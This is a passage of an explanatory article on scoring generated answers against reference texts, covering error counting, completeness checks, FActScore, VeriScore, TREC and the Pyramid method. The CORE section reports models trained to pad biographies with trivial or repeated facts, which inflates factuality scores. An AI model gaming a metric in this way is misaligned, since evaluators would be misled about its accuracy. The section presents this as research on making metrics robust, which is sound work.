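# Counting errors and checking completeness separately when grading generated answers against a reference text

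## How an answer is compared with a reference text

People who build or buy language models often judge the models' long answers, summaries, clinical notes and reports by comparing each one with a trusted text, called the reference text. The reference text may be a specimen answer, an expert's summary of the same document, or a list of facts that a good answer should contain. The grader is the person or program that makes the comparison. A language model given written instructions for grading is called a model grader.

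An answer can fall short of its reference text by including claims that are wrong or unsupported, or by leaving out things that the reference text contains. Either can happen without the other. For example, a one-sentence answer can be entirely correct but leave out so much that it is nearly useless, while a ten-page answer can cover every required point and still include a few made-up claims.

The reference text is often based on a source, such as a transcript, an article or an image, and the answer should be true to that source. The source may contain much more than the reference text, because whoever wrote the reference text had to choose what to include.

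### Two lists and two differences

Graders usually break both texts into short units that each make one checkable claim, rather than comparing the whole texts at once. Units from the answer are called statements, and units from the reference text are called reference items (some of the literature calls them nuggets or content units). The grader then compares the two lists. Statements with no match in the reference text are candidate errors, and reference items with no match in the answer are omissions.

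In an invented example, the source is the transcript of a medical consultation. The reference text is a doctor's summary with eight items, and the answer is a language model's summary with ten statements.

| Reference item | Statement in the answer | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The cough began three weeks ago | She has had a cough for three weeks | Match |
| The cough is worse at night | It gets worse at night | Match |
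| She has never smoked | She is a lifelong non-smoker | Match |
| Her father had asthma | Her father was asthmatic | Match |
| The doctor ordered a chest X-ray | She is to have a chest X-ray | Match |
| She takes 10 mg of her blood-pressure drug a day | She takes 5 mg of her blood-pressure drug a day | Contradiction |
| She is allergic to penicillin | none | Omission |
| She will come back in two weeks | none | Omission |
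| none | She teaches at a primary school | Addition, true |
| none | She has tried a cough syrup | Addition, true |
| none | She has no fever | Addition, true |
| none | She has lost weight | Addition, false |

Five statements in the answer do not match the reference. One is the wrong dose, and the other four are additions, meaning statements that neither match nor contradict any reference item. Only the dose and the weight loss are errors. The transcript supports the other three statements, which the doctor left out of the summary. Comparing the answer with the reference does not separate the true additions from the false one, so the grader has to check the source or other evidence.

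Reference minus answer contains three items that the answer failed to convey: the allergy and the return visit, which it omits, and the dose, which it gets wrong. The wrong dose also appears in answer minus reference, as an incorrect statement.

### Precision, recall and the F-measure

Precision is the share of the answer's statements that are correct or supported. Recall is the share of the reference items that the answer covers (measures of citation quality use the word for something else). Both terms come from information retrieval, and researchers were applying them to extracted facts by the early 1990s. The Message Understanding Conferences tested programs that read articles and filled in forms, and scored each form against a key that people had written. For the fifth conference, in 1993, Chinchor and Sundheim (*MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*) sorted the entries into correct, partly correct,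 incorrect, missing and spurious. Recall was the number of correct entries divided by the number the program should have produced, and precision was the number of correct entries divided by the number it did produce, with half credit for a partial match. They also reported missing entries as "undergeneration" and spurious entries as "overgeneration". *ActReview* (2026), which concerns machine-written peer reviews of scientific papers, uses similar terms, labeling unmatched reference claims under-generation and unmatched generated claims over-generation.

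In the consultation, recall is 5/8, or 0.625. Precision depends on what the grader does with the additions. There are three ways to treat them, and the consultation gives a different figure under each:

- If every unmatched statement counts against the answer, precision is 5/10.
- If true additions earn credit, precision is 8/10.
- If only contradictions count against the answer, precision is 5/6, because the additions drop out of the fraction altogether.

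Counting only contradictions is the most lenient choice here, for the poor reason that it leaves out the invented weight loss along with the three true additions. Recall is 5/8 whichever way errors are counted. True extra detail never raises recall, however useful it may be to the reader, because recall counts only the items in the reference text.

The F-measure folds the two numbers into one. It is a weighted harmonic mean:

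F = (β² + 1) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

P is precision, R is recall, and β sets how much recall matters relative to precision. When β = 1, the two count equally and the result is F1, their harmonic mean. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. Chinchor and Sundheim wanted this because it rewards balanced systems. For example, precision and recall of 50% each give an F1 of 0.50, while precision of 80% and recall of 20% give 0.32, even though both pairs have an ordinary average of 50%.

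For the consultation, the same answer gets an F1 of 0.56 if all additions count against it and 0.70 if the true ones earn credit. The choice of β also changes the score, though less in this case. When all additions count against the answer, treating recall as twice as important as precision gives 0.60, and treating it as half as important gives 0.52.

An empty list can leave a fraction undefined. For example, an answer with no statements has no precision. Evaluators need a rule for such cases. *ActReview* counts an empty answer as a correct abstention if the reference is also empty, and as under-generation if it is not.

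### Why a wrong value lowers both measures

The dose error sits in both set differences, so it costs the answer twice. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, give formulas that make this plain. Their metric compares structured data with prose, for instance a set of facts about Marie Curie with a paragraph meant to express them. The data serve as the reference text. A language model that the researchers trained for the purpose labels each fact in the data as correct, incorrect or omitted, and lists as extra whatever the paragraph adds. Then:

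precision = correct / (correct + incorrect + extra)

recall = correct / (correct + incorrect + omitted)

"Incorrect" facts count in the denominators of both precision and recall, "extra" facts only in that of precision, and "omitted" facts only in that of recall. In the Curie example, the paragraph gets three of five facts right, gives the birthplace as Krakow instead of Warsaw, leaves out the year of death and adds two facts that are not in the data. Precision is 3/6, recall is 3/5 and F1 is 0.55.

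In the consultation example, correcting the dose would raise precision from 5/10 to 6/10 and recall from 5/8 to 6/8. Deleting the invented weight loss would raise precision to 5/9 and leave recall unchanged. If the doctor's summary had one more item that the answer omitted, recall would fall to 5/9 and precision would stay the same.

The line between a wrong value and an omission is partly a matter of convention. Each fact in XQDT has a subject, a relation and an object. A fact is incorrect if one element is wrong or if the subject and object are swapped. If two or more elements are wrong, the fact counts as omitted, because nobody could recognise it any longer. If the data contains "Paris is the capital of France" and the answer contains "Berlin is the capital of Germany", the fact about Paris is therefore omitted. The sentence about Berlin has no counterpart in the data, so it fits the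 definition of extra. Counting one omission and one extra gives the same precision and recall as counting one incorrect fact, because both add the same amount to the two denominators, but it records two errors instead of one.

This equivalence also explains a property of F1 to which Makhoul, Kubala and colleagues (2000), in *Performance Measures For Information Extraction*, objected. They rewrote the shortfall from a perfect score as

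1 − F1 = (S + (D + I)/2) / (C + S + (D + I)/2)

where C counts correct entries, S wrong values, D omissions and I additions. The consultation gives (1 + 3)/(5 + 1 + 3), or 0.44, which is 1 minus 0.56. An omission or an addition carries half the weight of a wrong value. Makhoul and colleagues saw no reason for the discount and argued that it makes systems look better than they are. They are right if the aim is to count mistakes. The weighting is less arbitrary than it looks, though: a wrong value leaves one unmatched unit on each side, while an omission or an addition leaves one in total.

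XQDT gives no partial credit. A fact with one wrong element adds nothing to recall, as if it were absent, and also lowers precision. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people are often more forgiving, so XQDT scores and human scores may differ in level.

### Deciding when two units match

The example so far has assumed that the matches are known. In practice, the subtraction has to match statements by meaning rather than exact wording. "She has never smoked" and "She is a lifelong non-smoker" have only one word in common. A program that looks for identical strings would leave both unmatched and report an addition and an omission where there is neither. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*, rejected exact string matching for this reason when they compared facts from Wikipedia biographies in different languages.

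An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar content get similar lists. Comparing these lists helps find related sentences, but it doesn't reliably separate agreement from contradiction, because a contradiction is usually about the same thing as the fact it contradicts. In the biographies, pairs that matched fully or partly had average similarities between 0.843 and 0.960, depending on the kind of match, and contradictory pairs averaged 0.885, so no threshold could have separated the two groups. Song and colleagues therefore used similarity only to shortlist candidates and had a language model decide whether each pair agreed, partly agreed, conflicted or was unrelated.

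Grading also requires choosing which pairs of units to judge, and one approach is to give every unit at most one partner. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) does this for 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten elements, such as the films that won a given award over a given period. A program splits both lists into elements and scores the word overlap of every possible pair. An assignment algorithm then picks the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total overlap, and a model grader marks each chosen pair correct or incorrect. Elements of the answer without a partner count as incorrect. In one example, the reference lists four works by the singer Dua Lipa and the answer lists two of them, so precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.67.

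Pairing first makes the number of judgements grow with the length of the list and not with its square, which matters when each judgement is a call to a large model. It also has the grader judge one element at a time. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report that a model grader given the full list tends to accept it when most of the elements look plausible. Their scores had a correlation of 0.965 with human grades over 571 answers.

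The other approach does not use pairs. *RAGCHECKER* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), an early implementation, evaluates systems that retrieve documents and then write an answer from them. A language model splits both the answer and the reference text into claims. A checker then tests whether the whole reference text implies each claim from the answer, and whether the whole answer implies each claim from the reference text. Precision and recall use separate counts of successes, and the two counts can differ.

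One-to-one matching and checking each unit against the whole of the other text give different scores when one statement covers two items. Suppose the model's summary had combined its first two statements into "She has had a cough for three weeks, and it is worse at night." If the grader doesn't split that sentence, the answer has nine statements, and the four that match cover five reference items. Checking against the whole text gives a precision of 4/9 and a recall of 5/8. One-to-one matching pairs the cough sentence with only one reference item, so precision is still 4/9 but recall drops to 4/8, and the grader reports an item as missing even though the summary includes it. The XQDT formulas also assume that units correspond one to one, because they use the same count of correct units as the numerator for both precision and recall.

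Repeating a correct statement can raise strict precision. If the summary mentioned the three-week cough three more times, the reference text would imply every repeat, and strict precision would rise from 5/10 to 8/13. Under one-to-one matching, there would be no unmatched statement in the reference text left to pair with the repeats, so precision would fall to 5/13. Neither figure describes the answer well, because the repeats make it longer without changing its accuracy.

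There are fixes for both problems. *FactReview* (2026), a system for checking the claims in scientific papers under review, splits compound statements and merges duplicates before matching. Song and colleagues allow many-to-many matches but give them less credit. A statement that matches several reference items counts less towards precision, and a reference item matched by several statements counts less towards recall.

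Splitting texts into claims can cause problems when one list is more finely divided than the other. *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool for answering questions about research papers, counts a claim as matched if any claim on the other side is similar enough. According to its evaluation, precision will be too low when the reference claims are coarser than the extracted ones, since a valid small claim may not resemble any single large one. RAGCHECKER's whole-text check is less affected, because a coarse sentence still implies its parts.

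Sometimes only one of the lists exists in advance. In XQDT, the reference is ready-made data, so a checker looking for omissions can copy facts from its input. But to report an extra fact, it must find the fact in running prose and phrase it as a unit. On artificial test errors, GPT-5.1 with written instructions scored an F1 of 82% at identifying omitted facts and 18% at identifying extra ones. The best specially trained model scored 97% and 81%. The test required each fact to be reproduced exactly, so phrasing explains some of the gap. It doesn't explain all of it, because people also struggle to identify extra facts. On a set of restaurant descriptions, human annotators agreed little better than chance about which texts contained added information.

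Once a grader has found the answer claims that the reference text does not imply, it has to decide how to count them. Ru and colleagues count them all as incorrect and then trace where they came from. For their best system, which used GPT-4, on average 62% of the claims matched the reference text, about 32% did not match but came from passages the system had retrieved, and about 6% had no support in either the reference text or the retrieved passages. Retrieved passages can be wrong or irrelevant, so not all of the 32% are harmless, but comparison with the reference text cannot show that they are all errors. Even so, over 280 pairs of answers, differences in F1, the combined score, correlated at 0.62 with annotators' overall preferences, compared with 0.70 between one annotator and another.

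The matching step makes mistakes whatever the method, and a missed match, like a wrong value, creates both a false addition and a false omission. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that their word-overlap step correctly aligned list elements, mostly names and titles, 99.7% of the time. *FactReview* matches longer claims, and a result that holds only under narrow conditions must not match a broader one. An audit of 600 candidate pairs found that 96.4% of its accepted matches were right and that the procedure found 94.1% of the true matches. At the second rate, an answer that covers 100 reference items will appear to omit about six of them.

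## The case for counting errors

An evaluator who only wants to find an answer's errors needs just one of the two lists, the list of statements in the answer. The grader checks each statement against evidence, and nobody has to write down what the answer should have contained.

Supporters of this approach argue that errors can do more harm than omissions. In the consultation example, a nurse may give a wrong dose stated in the summary but can look up a missing one. The missing penicillin allergy fits the argument less well, since nothing in the summary would prompt anyone to look for it.

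OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that "errors are worse than abstentions". Its example is SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini model answered 24% of them correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. Someone who acts on the answers would do better with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which gives almost as many right answers and about a third as many wrong ones, but a ranking by correct answers alone puts o4-mini slightly ahead.

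One person can also show an error to another by pointing to the sentence and the evidence against it. To show an omission, they must first establish that the missing fact belonged in the answer. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023), two freelancers separately labeled a tenth of the data and agreed between 88% and 96% of the time, depending on which system had written the text. In *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), three annotators labeled 50 statements using search results, and all three chose the same label for 82% of them.

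Error counting is also easy to extend to new questions. After testing their method on biographies of 183 people, Min and colleagues used an automated version to score 6,500 biographies of 500 others. They needed a Wikipedia page for each person, but no list of what a good biography would include.

### From an answer to a score

The full procedure has four steps: extract the statements, make each one understandable on its own, find evidence, and label the statement. VeriScore does the second step as part of extraction, and FActScore leaves it out.

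First, a language model breaks the text into what Min and colleagues call atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. They split sentences this way because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Labeling whole sentences would either treat a sentence with one wrong date the same as a completely invented one or require a "partly supported" category, on which annotators tend to disagree.

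Extraction often removes context that the grader needs. FActScore produces statements such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. This matters less when every statement concerns one named person and the evidence is that person's Wikipedia page. VeriScore is meant for all kinds of text, so its extraction model receives each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after, and uses them to replace pronouns with names.

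To find evidence, FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia. VeriScore enters each statement into Google and collects up to ten results.

Min and colleagues' annotators marked each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the request. An answer's score is its precision, the share of all its facts that are supported, so irrelevant facts lower it. A model's FActScore is the average over the answers it gave, leaving out the requests it declined. The score rests on three assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come reasonably close to meeting them. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions.

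On FActScore, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which can search the web, 71.5%. PerplexityAI often copied irrelevant search results into its biographies, and would have scored about 85% if those irrelevant facts had been left out of the total. These figures are now out of date. In OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025, gpt-5-thinking with browsing enabled has an error rate of 1.0% on FActScore's prompts. OpenAI used its own grader, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable.

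Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built a model grader that retrieves passages and judges each fact true or false. For each system, the best version of the grader gave an average score within two percentage points of the human one, but its individual verdicts were less reliable. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately than a smaller model did, but most of its mistakes came from marking unsupported facts as true, which raised the average. The smaller model, combined with a second check, made more mistakes, but they largely cancelled out. A grader can therefore rank models well and still be a poor guide to which sentences to correct.

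VeriScore's annotators labeled 176 of 320 statements supported (55%), 9 contradicted (2.8%) and 135 inconclusive. Because there were so few contradictions, Song, Kim and Iyyer merged the contradicted and inconclusive statements into one category, "unsupported". On these statements, the merger raises the apparent error rate from 2.8% to 45%. Many of the inconclusive statements may be true, since the annotators also used that label when the search results didn't mention part of a statement. Using a model as the grader leads to the same problem. In a separate set of 80 statements, the model rejected the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, because no search result mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers. Song, Kim and Iyyer acknowledge that their method often can't establish whether such a statement is invented.

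### How extraction changes the score

The same answer can get different scores from two extraction methods even if every later verdict is correct. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that this happens whenever two models split a claim into different numbers of statements.

Song, Kim and Iyyer give an example from SAFE, a 2024 checker by Wei and colleagues that adapts FActScore's extraction instructions. SAFE split one claim about Longwood House into four statements: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the praise is unfounded, the original claim scores 0 out of 1, but the split version scores 2 out of 4 because the two trivial statements are true. Splitting can also multiply an error, since the unfounded praise now counts twice.

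Splitting an answer into claims has no natural stopping point. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) use the example that California and New York banned plastic bags, which divides naturally into one claim for each state. By the same logic, a program could go on to extract "California exists".

The effect may be smaller in practice than these examples suggest. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) examined two metrics for summaries, one that usually extracts three to six units and one that extracts far more. Within each metric, the number of units had little or no correlation with the score. This supports comparing summaries under one metric, but the two metrics could still give the same summary different scores.

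Vague statements cause a different problem, because the score then depends partly on how strict the grader is. A lenient grader will accept them and a strict one will call them unsupported. For example, SAFE extracted "All My Sons has key themes", which no evidence could refute. VeriScore's annotators encountered a statement about "a systematic review" in a named journal that didn't identify the review.

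The grader never checks statements that the extractor skips. If an answer contains ten checkable statements, two of them false, and the extractor misses both false ones, precision is 8/8. SAFE's relevance check is meant to discard statements not worth verifying, but Song, Kim and Iyyer found that it also removed checkable ones. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) repeats the criticism.

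### Measuring the quality of extraction

Metropolitansky and Larson propose testing the extraction step separately, for three properties. The extracted statements should follow from the answer (entailment). Together they should include what is checkable in the answer and leave out what isn't (coverage). Each should also keep the context that its verdict depends on (decontextualization).

To measure coverage, a language model breaks each sentence into elements and marks which ones are verifiable. In "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", the numbers of stars and stripes are verifiable, but "iconic" is not. If an extractor returns "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes", it has correctly selected a sentence with verifiable content but left out both numbers.

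To test whether a statement is missing context that matters, Metropolitansky and Larson have a model write the fullest version of it, search for evidence for both versions and check whether the verdict changes. Missing context that doesn't change the verdict isn't counted as a fault. For example, an extractor might take "John Smith supports government regulations" from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A search could find that he opposes regulating something else, and the grader would then reject a statement that was true of the podcast.

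They also built Claimify, an extractor that first removes unverifiable material from each sentence. It then drops the sentence if it is ambiguous and the context doesn't settle the meaning, which happened to between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model. Finally, it splits what remains. They compared Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o to run all four methods. DnD splits and clarifies sentences in a single step.

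| Method | Statements | Follow from the answer | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements left out | Context adequate (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

VeriScore's statements are almost all faithful, but they cover little more than half of the verifiable content, so errors in the rest go ungraded. DnD covers the most verifiable content but also includes most of the opinions and advice. Claimify comes closest to doing both jobs, although its designers also created the test. They manually reviewed 80 sentences and agreed with 97% of the coverage labels, which suggests that the measurement is sound.

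The last column varies much less. About a fifth of the statements from every method lost context that mattered. Restoring the context changed the verdict for 11% to 13% of statements. The other statements that had lost context kept their verdict, but on evidence that didn't support the fuller version, for instance because it was about someone else with the same name.

VeriScore's low coverage is surprising, because Song, Kim and Iyyer's annotators preferred its lists to SAFE's 93% of the time. They were choosing the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content. Unverifiable content is easy to see in a list, but finding missing content requires going back to the original text, so the annotators may have given more weight to unverifiable content than to omissions.

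Simpler material gives better results. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 statements that a model had extracted from 15 answers, some of them biographies. Of these, 409 were faithful and 397 made sense on their own. The model missed three statements.

### Methods in use in 2026

Researchers still use parts of the older methods. *Beyond Precision* (2026) takes its extraction procedure from VeriScore and its precision calculation from FActScore. Newer systems mostly try to reduce the cost or to avoid splitting everything. *EAVer* (2026) trains a single model to do the whole task and scores its extraction separately, penalizing missed statements and excessive splitting. It also reports how often the model accepts unsupported content.

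*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran several methods on the same 380 answers, which averaged 465 words. SAFE checked 94 statements per answer and VeriScore checked 34. Two faster methods from 2025 checked fewer, with 28 for VeriFastScore and 17 for FastFact. An error count therefore means little unless the extractor is named.

ElementCheck keeps sentences whole where it can. It maps which people, things and dates each sentence links. If the map is compact and connected, the grader judges the full sentence. Otherwise it judges each link, then rewrites the uncertain ones as small claims and searches again.

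Wang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported sentences that a method accepts and the share of unsupported sentences that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. With the small model GPT-4o-mini as grader, SAFE averaged 53.5%, VeriScore 64.5% and ElementCheck 64.8% over three datasets. SAFE's figure may be low partly because a sentence failed if any statement extracted from it failed, and SAFE extracts the most statements. VeriScore gave a verdict on 73.5% of sentences, ElementCheck on 80.9% and SAFE on 96.4%.

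A stronger grader can still get the count wrong. On the 380 answers, ElementCheck with GPT-5.1 rejected 80% of the unsupported sentences but also 33% of the supported ones. Human labels marked about four in five sentences as supported, so more than 60% of the rejections were false alarms, and the grader's count of unsupported sentences was roughly twice the human count. A second person can still check each rejection against the evidence, which is the advantage that supporters of error counting claim, but the total doesn't mean much until someone does.

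### Error counts and error rates

Suppose one answer has 2 errors in 10 statements and another has 2 errors in 40. The counts are equal, but the error rates are 20% and 5%. The count is more useful to someone who will read and use the whole answer, because it is the number of false statements they will encounter. The rate is more useful to someone who will take a single statement from the answer and wants to know how far to trust it.

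Averaging over several answers also requires choosing whether to weight each answer or each statement equally. The mean of the two rates is 12.5%, but pooling the statements gives 4 errors in 50, or 8%. FActScore averages the rates, so each answer has equal weight regardless of length.

A longer answer can have a lower error rate and still contain more errors. In Min and colleagues' automated scoring, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had about the same precision, but GPT-4 produced 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT 37. At equal precision, GPT-4's biographies contain about 1.6 times as many errors and 1.6 times as many correct facts as ChatGPT's.

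A third measure is the share of answers with at least one error. If each statement has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that an answer contains an error is about 10% with 10 statements and 33% with 40. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports both this share and the percentage of incorrect claims, as judged by a model with web access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. It reports how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one.

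OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, another chart from the GPT-5 system card, has enough detail to compare the measures. The last column below is calculated from the error rate and the number of correct claims.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
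| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-4o has a slightly higher error rate than o3 but makes slightly fewer errors per answer, because its answers are shorter. The gaps are too small to matter here, but they show that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking.

### Weighting errors by severity

FActScore treats a wrong birthplace and a wrong cause of death as equal, and a plain count would treat a wrong dose and a wrong hobby as equal too. Weighting the statements can fix this, with precision calculated as the total weight of the correct statements divided by the total weight of all statements. In the consultation, precision was 8/10 when true additions counted as correct. If the wrong dose has a weight of 5 and every other statement a weight of 1, precision drops to 8/14, or 57%.

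Choosing the 5 is difficult because how serious an error is depends on who will use the answer and for what. Two annotators are therefore likely to disagree about seriousness more often than about whether a source supports a date. Weighting errors thus reduces the agreement that made counting them attractive.

OpenAI's chart counts the answers with at least one major incorrect claim, which avoids the need for numerical weights. Between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, the share of incorrect claims fell by 65% and the share of answers with a major incorrect claim fell by 78%, so the plain error rate understated the improvement in serious errors. The drawback of this threshold is that an answer with five major errors counts the same as an answer with one.

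Evaluators can also account for severity when they choose questions. For the August 2026 update, OpenAI used a separate set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna's error rate was more than 60% lower than the older GPT-5.5 Instant's on these prompts, and roughly 30% lower on two other sets. A single average would have hidden this difference. The method still counts all errors within a medical answer equally.

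### The objection that saying little scores well

An answer that makes one safe statement has no errors, so its precision is perfect. Min and colleagues raised this problem with their own metric, FActScore, which a model can improve by declining more requests or writing less. Their example is a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

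Their first reply is to recommend reporting the share of requests declined and the average number of facts next to the score. The 7-billion-parameter versions of two open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, both had a precision of around 40%, but Alpaca gave 17 facts per biography and Vicuna 46. OpenAI similarly reports the number of correct claims per answer. gpt-5-thinking made far fewer errors than o3 while giving only slightly fewer correct claims, so brevity explains little of the improvement.

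Another reply is to penalise short answers. If an answer had fewer than ten statements, a simple version would multiply its precision by the number of statements divided by ten, so two correct statements would score 20% instead of 100%. VeriScore goes further and combines precision with a target number of supported statements, so it measures more than errors.

Penalizing short answers encourages padding. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to write biographies full of obvious facts, such as that a footballer is part of a squad. Its FActScore rose from 54% to 83%. A version trained to repeat itself scored 78%. They also falsified about half of the supported facts in ordinary biographies and added filler sentences. With enough filler, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

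CORE filters the statements before grading. It keeps a set in which no statement implies another, choosing the one with the greatest total weight. The weight of a statement is −log P, where P is the probability that it is true given only things that hold for anyone in the category, such as "this person exists". An obvious statement has a P close to 1 and a weight close to 0. After filtering, the score of the model that wrote obvious facts fell from 83% to 36% and that of the repetitive model from 78% to 22%, while the ordinary model's score only fell from 54% to 50%. On medical questions, the filter lowered the score of ordinary answers more, from 83% to 71%.

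CORE removes the reward for padding, but it can't detect a missing fact. It would keep most of the statements in the biography of Mary I, because they are specific, distinct and true.

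## The case for checking completeness against a list

The biography of Mary I that left out how she became queen would score well on the measures described so far, because they cover only the statements an answer makes. To notice the omission, a grader needs a list of what a good answer contains. People who favour this approach think the main question about an answer is whether it tells readers what they need to know. They worry most about failures like the missing penicillin allergy in the consultation example.

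The approach works only if people can agree on what belongs in the list. It also needs a way to stop an answer from scoring well by including everything. Researchers had developed ways to handle both problems by 2003.

### Required facts and a length allowance

*Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a pilot study at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Six research teams built programs to answer 25 questions, such as "What is mold?" and "Who is Colin Powell?". The programs answered with fragments of text, and the teams submitted eight full sets of answers, called runs.

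Two assessors, one of whom had written the question, judged every answer. Each assessor listed facts about the subject, drawing on all the programs' answers and on the question writer's definition. They marked a fact as vital if a good definition had to include it. Then they marked which facts each answer contained, counting repeats once.

This was enough to calculate recall. Precision also requires the total number of facts in the answer, and in an earlier trial the assessors had found counting them unworkable. Voorhees gives the example of a fragment about the actor Christopher Reeve, "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". The fragment could contain one fact or several, depending on whether the day, the network and the remake each count. Recall could not be the only measure, because a program could get a perfect score on every question by returning the entire document collection.

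Voorhees therefore used length as a rough substitute for precision:

recall = vital items found / vital items in the list

allowance = 100 characters × all items found, vital or not

precision = 1 if the answer is within the allowance, otherwise 1 − (length − allowance) / length

Length excludes spaces, and an answer twice as long as its allowance has a precision of 0.5. Finding a non-vital item doesn't raise recall, but it adds 100 characters to the allowance, so an answer can include the item without a penalty for its length. The final score is the F-measure with β = 5. Voorhees calls the 5 arbitrary, but says it reflects the assessors' emphasis on content and how crude length is as a measure.

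For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", one assessor listed six facts. Three were vital: that he was an actor, his accident, and his treatment or therapy. The other three were his activism on spinal cord injuries, his autobiography and his activism on embryo research. One program's answer mentioned the acting, the accident and the activism on spinal injuries. Its recall is 2/3, because it has two of the three vital items, and its allowance is 300 characters, because it has three items in all. The answer is only about 170 characters long, so its precision is 1:

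F = (26 × 1 × 2/3) / (25 × 1 + 2/3) = 0.675

At β = 5, length makes little difference. If the answer had been 600 characters long, precision would have dropped to 0.5, but F would have dropped only to 0.658. Under F1, the same change would have lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.57.

The table gives the average F for each run under each assessor's judgements.

| Run | Average length in characters | Question's author | Other assessor |
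|---|---|---|---|
| F | 936 | 0.688 | 0.757 |
| A | 1,121 | 0.606 | 0.687 |
| D | 282 | 0.568 | 0.669 |
| G | 165 | 0.562 | 0.671 |
| E | 534 | 0.555 | 0.657 |
| B | 1,237 | 0.467 | 0.522 |
| C | 85 | 0.349 | 0.384 |
| H | 34 | 0.330 | 0.365 |

The two rankings are the same except that D and G, which were almost tied, swap places. Both also fit the overall marks the assessors gave before making any lists, which put F first, A second, and C and H at the bottom. But the second assessor's scores are higher for every run, by up to 0.11, so a score means little unless you know who judged the answers.

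Voorhees concluded that people agree well enough about which facts a definition needs. But she bases this on the rankings and doesn't report how much the two assessors' lists overlapped. With only eight runs, several of them far apart, the rankings could have stayed much the same despite a fair amount of disagreement about individual facts. The rankings also depend on β, and the terse run G overtook F when Voorhees gave precision more weight.

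NIST later used the method in its annual Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2005) reports that a β of 5 favoured recall too heavily, and the 2004 conference used 3. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* reports that with 50 questions, two runs had to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence that the difference was real. Few runs in 2003 differed by that much.

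Inconsistent grading was a smaller problem. In 2004, the assessors graded 13 pairs of runs whose answers to these questions were identical. In one pair, 12 of the 64 questions received different scores, but the two runs' averages differed by only 0.012, the largest difference for any pair. As with the FActScore grader, mistakes on individual answers largely cancelled out in the average.

### Letting several people decide what matters

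In Voorhees's method, a single assessor decides which facts are vital. The Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau proposed in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), uses the choices of several people instead. It gives each fact a weight equal to the number of human summaries that include it.

They were responding to problems at the Document Understanding Conference, a series of tests for summarization programs. In 2003, four people wrote summaries of each set of documents, but the graders compared every other summary with just one of the four. Human-written summaries scored as low as 0.1, while machine summaries scored as high as 0.5. Good writers choose different facts, so a good summary could score badly because it differed from the reference.

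In the Pyramid method, annotators look for passages in the human summaries that express the same content, even if the wording differs. Each piece of content becomes a unit no longer than a clause, weighted by the number of summaries that include it. For example, all four summaries of one set of articles said that two Libyans had been accused of the Lockerbie bombing, so that unit has a weight of 4. Three of them dated the indictment to 1991, so the date has a weight of 3. Sorting the units by weight usually produces a pyramid, with a few units at the top that appear in every summary and many at the bottom that appear in only one.

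The score for a new summary is:

P = D / Max

D is the total weight of the units in the summary, and units that aren't in the pyramid count as zero. Max is the highest total that any summary with the same number of units could reach.

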